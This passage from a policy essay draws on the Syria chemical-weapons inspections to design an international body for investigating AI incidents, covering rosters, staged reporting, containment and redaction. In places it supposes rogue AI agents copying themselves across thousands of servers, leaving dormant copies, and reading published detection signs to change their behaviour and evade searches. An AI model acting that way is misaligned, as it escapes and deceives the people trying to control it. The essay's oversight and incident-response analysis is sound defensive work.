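The inspectors could work so quickly because they had prepared. Local doctors gathered 80 survivors who met the mission's criteria, and the inspectors chose 36 to examine. They took blood from 34, collected 30 samples of soil, metal and other materials, and interviewed more than 50 people. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until the mission's office packed and sealed them. OPCW laboratory staff received the samples at Rotterdam airport on 31 August while Syrian representatives watched. One laboratory found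 signs of sarin in 85% of the blood samples, and another found them in 91%.

The mission reported 16 days later that it had "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin rockets. That standard is more demanding than the IIT's. The mission reported before it had one laboratory's urine test results or the final analysis of the interviews. Its December report added later results, which confirmed the conclusion.

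The five-month wait weakened the evidence available from Khan al-Asal. Fighting kept the inspectors away from the site, and they judged that samples taken six months after the attack would be of negligible value anyway. Syria could not find the blood samples it had taken from victims. Russia supplied a report that its own investigators had collected samples containing sarin, but the mission could not verify the samples' chain of custody. The mission still concluded from interviews and hospital records that someone had used chemical weapons, but it could not examine the munition.

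The mission's terms did not let it investigate who was responsible for the Ghouta attack, as Global Issues' *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) noted. The United States, Britain and France immediately said the report proved that government forces were responsible, according to Charbonneau and Nichols, in *U.N. Confirms Sarin Used in Syria Attack; U.S., UK, France Blame Assad*. The mission had also published the directions from which two rockets had arrived. Human Rights Watch and the *New York Times* extended those lines on a map and found that they crossed at a Syrian army base. Analysts later estimated that the larger rocket could fly only two or three kilometres, far less than the distance to the base. This weakened one of the most widely quoted arguments against the government, but did not clear it of responsibility.

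### A roster of experts

Ban sent the mission under the Secretary-General's mechanism, which the General Assembly created in 1987 to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. According to the German peace research institute PRIF (2026), the mechanism does not depend on the Security Council, but a state that requests an investigation must supply sufficiently convincing evidence.

The mechanism has no standing team of investigators. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps the list (UNODA, *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*). In July 2026 the list had 649 experts available for missions, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism* (2026). For the Ghouta investigation, Ban also borrowed staff from the OPCW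 and the World Health Organization. The OPCW now handles chemical cases in its member states, so UNODA has concentrated on preparing for biological attacks.

The mechanism does not cover AI incidents, but the General Assembly could create a similar one for them. A roster would be much cheaper than a standing team, and governments could argue about nominations before any state was under suspicion. But the experts might be unprepared. When the UN used the mechanism in Syria, it had not used it for more than twenty years, according to UNODA's *High Representative briefs member States on the lessons-learned exercise* (2015). The basic training course in July 2026 was the seventh since 2022 and had 16 participants. If the others were about the same size, only about 110 of the 649 experts have taken it.

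An AI roster would go out of date much faster, because someone who last studied a leading model two years ago might not understand the current ones. A small permanent staff could run exercises at least once a year and keep secure computers ready, and the roster could supply most of the people for an investigation.

### Why waiting is more dangerous with AI

The Ghouta rockets had finished doing harm before anyone investigated them. An AI system might still be acting while investigators wrote their report. Suppose that agents start with one rented server and double the number every two days. After 26 days, the time the Ghouta report took, they would have:

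2¹³ = 8,192 servers

Lack of money would probably stop them sooner, but even a few doublings would make the search much harder.

Evidence also disappears. The Ghouta inspectors collected their samples within eight days of the attack, whereas METR's team first visited OpenAI 18 days after the intrusion began. If a hosting company kept its traffic records for only two weeks, even METR's pace would have been too slow to obtain records from the first days of the intrusion.

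The emergency response can also destroy evidence. Gruetzemacher describes containment as cutting off what an AI system runs on, such as data centres, networks and, in the worst cases, electrical power. The framework recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt stock trading, and a response that still functions when verification is working poorly. That is sensible, since some incidents could move faster than officials can decide. But a server that loses power also loses the contents of its working memory, which might include an agent's latest instructions or the key to its encrypted files.

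Engineers can often avoid this loss by disconnecting a machine from the network while leaving it switched on, then copying its memory before its disks. On many cloud systems, they can freeze a virtual machine and save its state. If neither method is safe, they should shut the machine down and record who did so, when, and what was running. Investigators should not treat the missing memory as suspicious if the engineers made that record at the time.

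Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because dormant copies of the system might restart. So officials would need investigators to help look for copies before they reconnected anything, probably long before a full report was ready.

### Reporting in stages

An AI body could publish its work in three stages. The deadlines below are proposals, and the last follows the Security Council's 90-day limit for the JIM's first report.

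| Stage | Deadline | What it may claim | What it must leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation notice | 12 hours | A state has reported an incident, and certain records may matter | Whether the report is true |
| First finding | 7 days | Whether AI agents probably caused the damage, which networks they reached, and whether they are still active | Who ran them, whether anyone directed them, and whether this was a loss of control |
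| Full report | 90 days, even without access | A graded answer to each part of the question | Legal responsibility |

The preservation notice would go to the victims, the suspected operator, and the hosting and network companies in between. It would contain no accusation, so a company could comply without taking sides. It should never delay containment.

The first finding could rely mainly on the victims' logs, which, unlike chemical samples, don't have to be flown to a laboratory. It should list the checks still in progress, as the Ghouta report did, and tell network operators how to recognise the agents. If it gives the addresses of servers, it should say whether the agents might only have been passing through them. Otherwise governments could use the addresses to infer where the agents came from, as they used the flight paths in the Ghouta report to infer where the rockets were launched.

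Some governments would be frustrated if the body appeared to know on day three whose agents were responsible and would not say. The first finding should be able to name the operator only if the operator admits that the agents are its own and its records match the victims' logs. That finding would still leave open whether anyone gave an order.

Work done at this speed will contain mistakes. The text of the Ghouta report gives the share of blood samples from Zamalka that tested positive in the two laboratories as 91% and 85%, but the table has 84% and 79%. The higher figures are the totals for both sites. The error did not affect the conclusion, and readers could find it because the mission had printed the table.

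If a more serious error could lead a government to cut off the wrong network, the body should contact that government directly and publish a new numbered version the same day. It should leave the old version online, explain what changed, and list any other conclusions that relied on the mistake. A correction that lowers a grade should appear as prominently as the original finding.

### What states did with the findings on Syria

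The IIT's first report led the OPCW to act against Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states adopted a decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), that took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office. According to Newsday, no member had received this penalty before.

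The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. *Sanctioning Syria*, a post on the chemical disarmament blog The Trench, compares this with the vote of 82 to 24 that created the IIT. Of the 24 states that opposed the IIT, two voted in favour this time and eight, including India and South Africa, abstained. No state went from yes to no, though six former supporters, including Mexico and Nigeria, abstained. The published finding may have weakened the opposition, but The Trench points out that one cannot tell from the figures why states changed their votes.

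Syria's closest allies did not change their positions. Iran (2021) called the IIT's mandate illegal, and Russia's UN envoy accused Western governments of using the OPCW as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

The Security Council had done even less with earlier findings. In September 2013 it said it would impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. By late 2016 the JIM had blamed government forces for three attacks, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017.

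Findings can also help prosecutors. The OPCW has an agreement to share evidence with the IIIM, and the IIT keeps its records in a form that courts can use. In November 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was still head of state when the judges issued it, and judges then issued another. Survivors and campaign groups had brought much of the evidence, so the warrants do not show how much the international findings contributed.

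Assad's fall changed far more than the suspension had. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from his time in power. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after a report that it had completed every required measure. In November 2025 the members instead let the Executive Council restore those rights "taking into account any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) stated that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", DW reported.

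### Are findings futile without enforcement?

Syria's record gives sceptics plenty of support. The Trench counts more than 300 chemical attacks by the Syrian government between 2014 and 2018, all before the IIT had published anything. Syria did not give up its remaining weapons after losing its vote at the OPCW. Its new envoy to the organisation says the Assad government used chemical weapons as late as 5 December 2024, three days before it fell, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*.

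Ghouta is a poor counterexample. Syria did agree to give up its declared chemical weapons that September, but the American threat to bomb it probably mattered more than the inspectors' work. The United States and Russia reached their deal on 14 September, two days before the UN report came out.

The findings did make denial harder to sustain. According to the 2021 decision, Syria could not have declared and destroyed its whole stockpile if it had used sarin at Ltamenah. Inspectors later found the hidden munitions. In October 2025, the Executive Council could describe "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government without arguing the point again (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025). A record like this can help a court or a new government, but it does little for people who are being attacked.

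The sceptics' argument is weaker for AI because other states could often use a finding without forcing the suspect to do anything. They could block the agents' servers, repair the flaw the agents had exploited and search their own networks for copies, all without a Security Council vote. A government that had really lost control might also accept help that it had been too embarrassed to request. The argument is stronger if only the suspect can stop the system, for example by shutting down a military data centre that it insists is harmless. A finding could then increase the pressure on that government to act, but would not itself stop the system.

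### What to publish and what to hold back

The Ghouta report replaced survivors' names with numbers, but for seven of them it also printed their age, sex, neighbourhood and how many relatives they had lost, so neighbours could easily have recognised them. The OPCW's IIT is more cautious. Its public report on Kafr Zeita blacks out even the name of the president who fled Syria in December 2024, although newspapers around the world had printed it.

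An AI body would need to protect witnesses too, and would also have to keep some unusual secrets. Its report might describe an unfixed software flaw, the instructions that triggered the agents' behaviour, or the signs by which operators recognise the agents. Criminals could use the flaw or the instructions, and agents that were still running could read about the signs and change their behaviour. The body should share the signs only with network operators until the search for copies is over. For software flaws, it could follow a common practice among security researchers of giving the maker about 90 days to fix a problem before publishing it.

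The body should decide on redactions itself, unlike in the July investigation, where OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. It should label each deletion with the reason, such as "witness" or "unfixed flaw", and a date for reviewing it. Embarrassment to a government should never be a valid reason.

Outsiders could still check much of a redacted report. The body could publish its search programs along with invented logs, so anyone could test whether the programs missed things. Experts chosen by the accuser, the accused and an uninvolved country could read the full version on the body's computers. Each expert could then publish a short statement on whether the redacted passages supported the conclusions.

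The body could also publish a hash of each deleted passage, so that readers could check the passage against it when the body released the text years later. A simple hash would be unsafe for short passages. If the deleted words were the name of one of six engineers, anyone could hash all six names and see which one matched. The body would need to add a long random string to the passage before hashing it, and keep that string secret until it released the passage.
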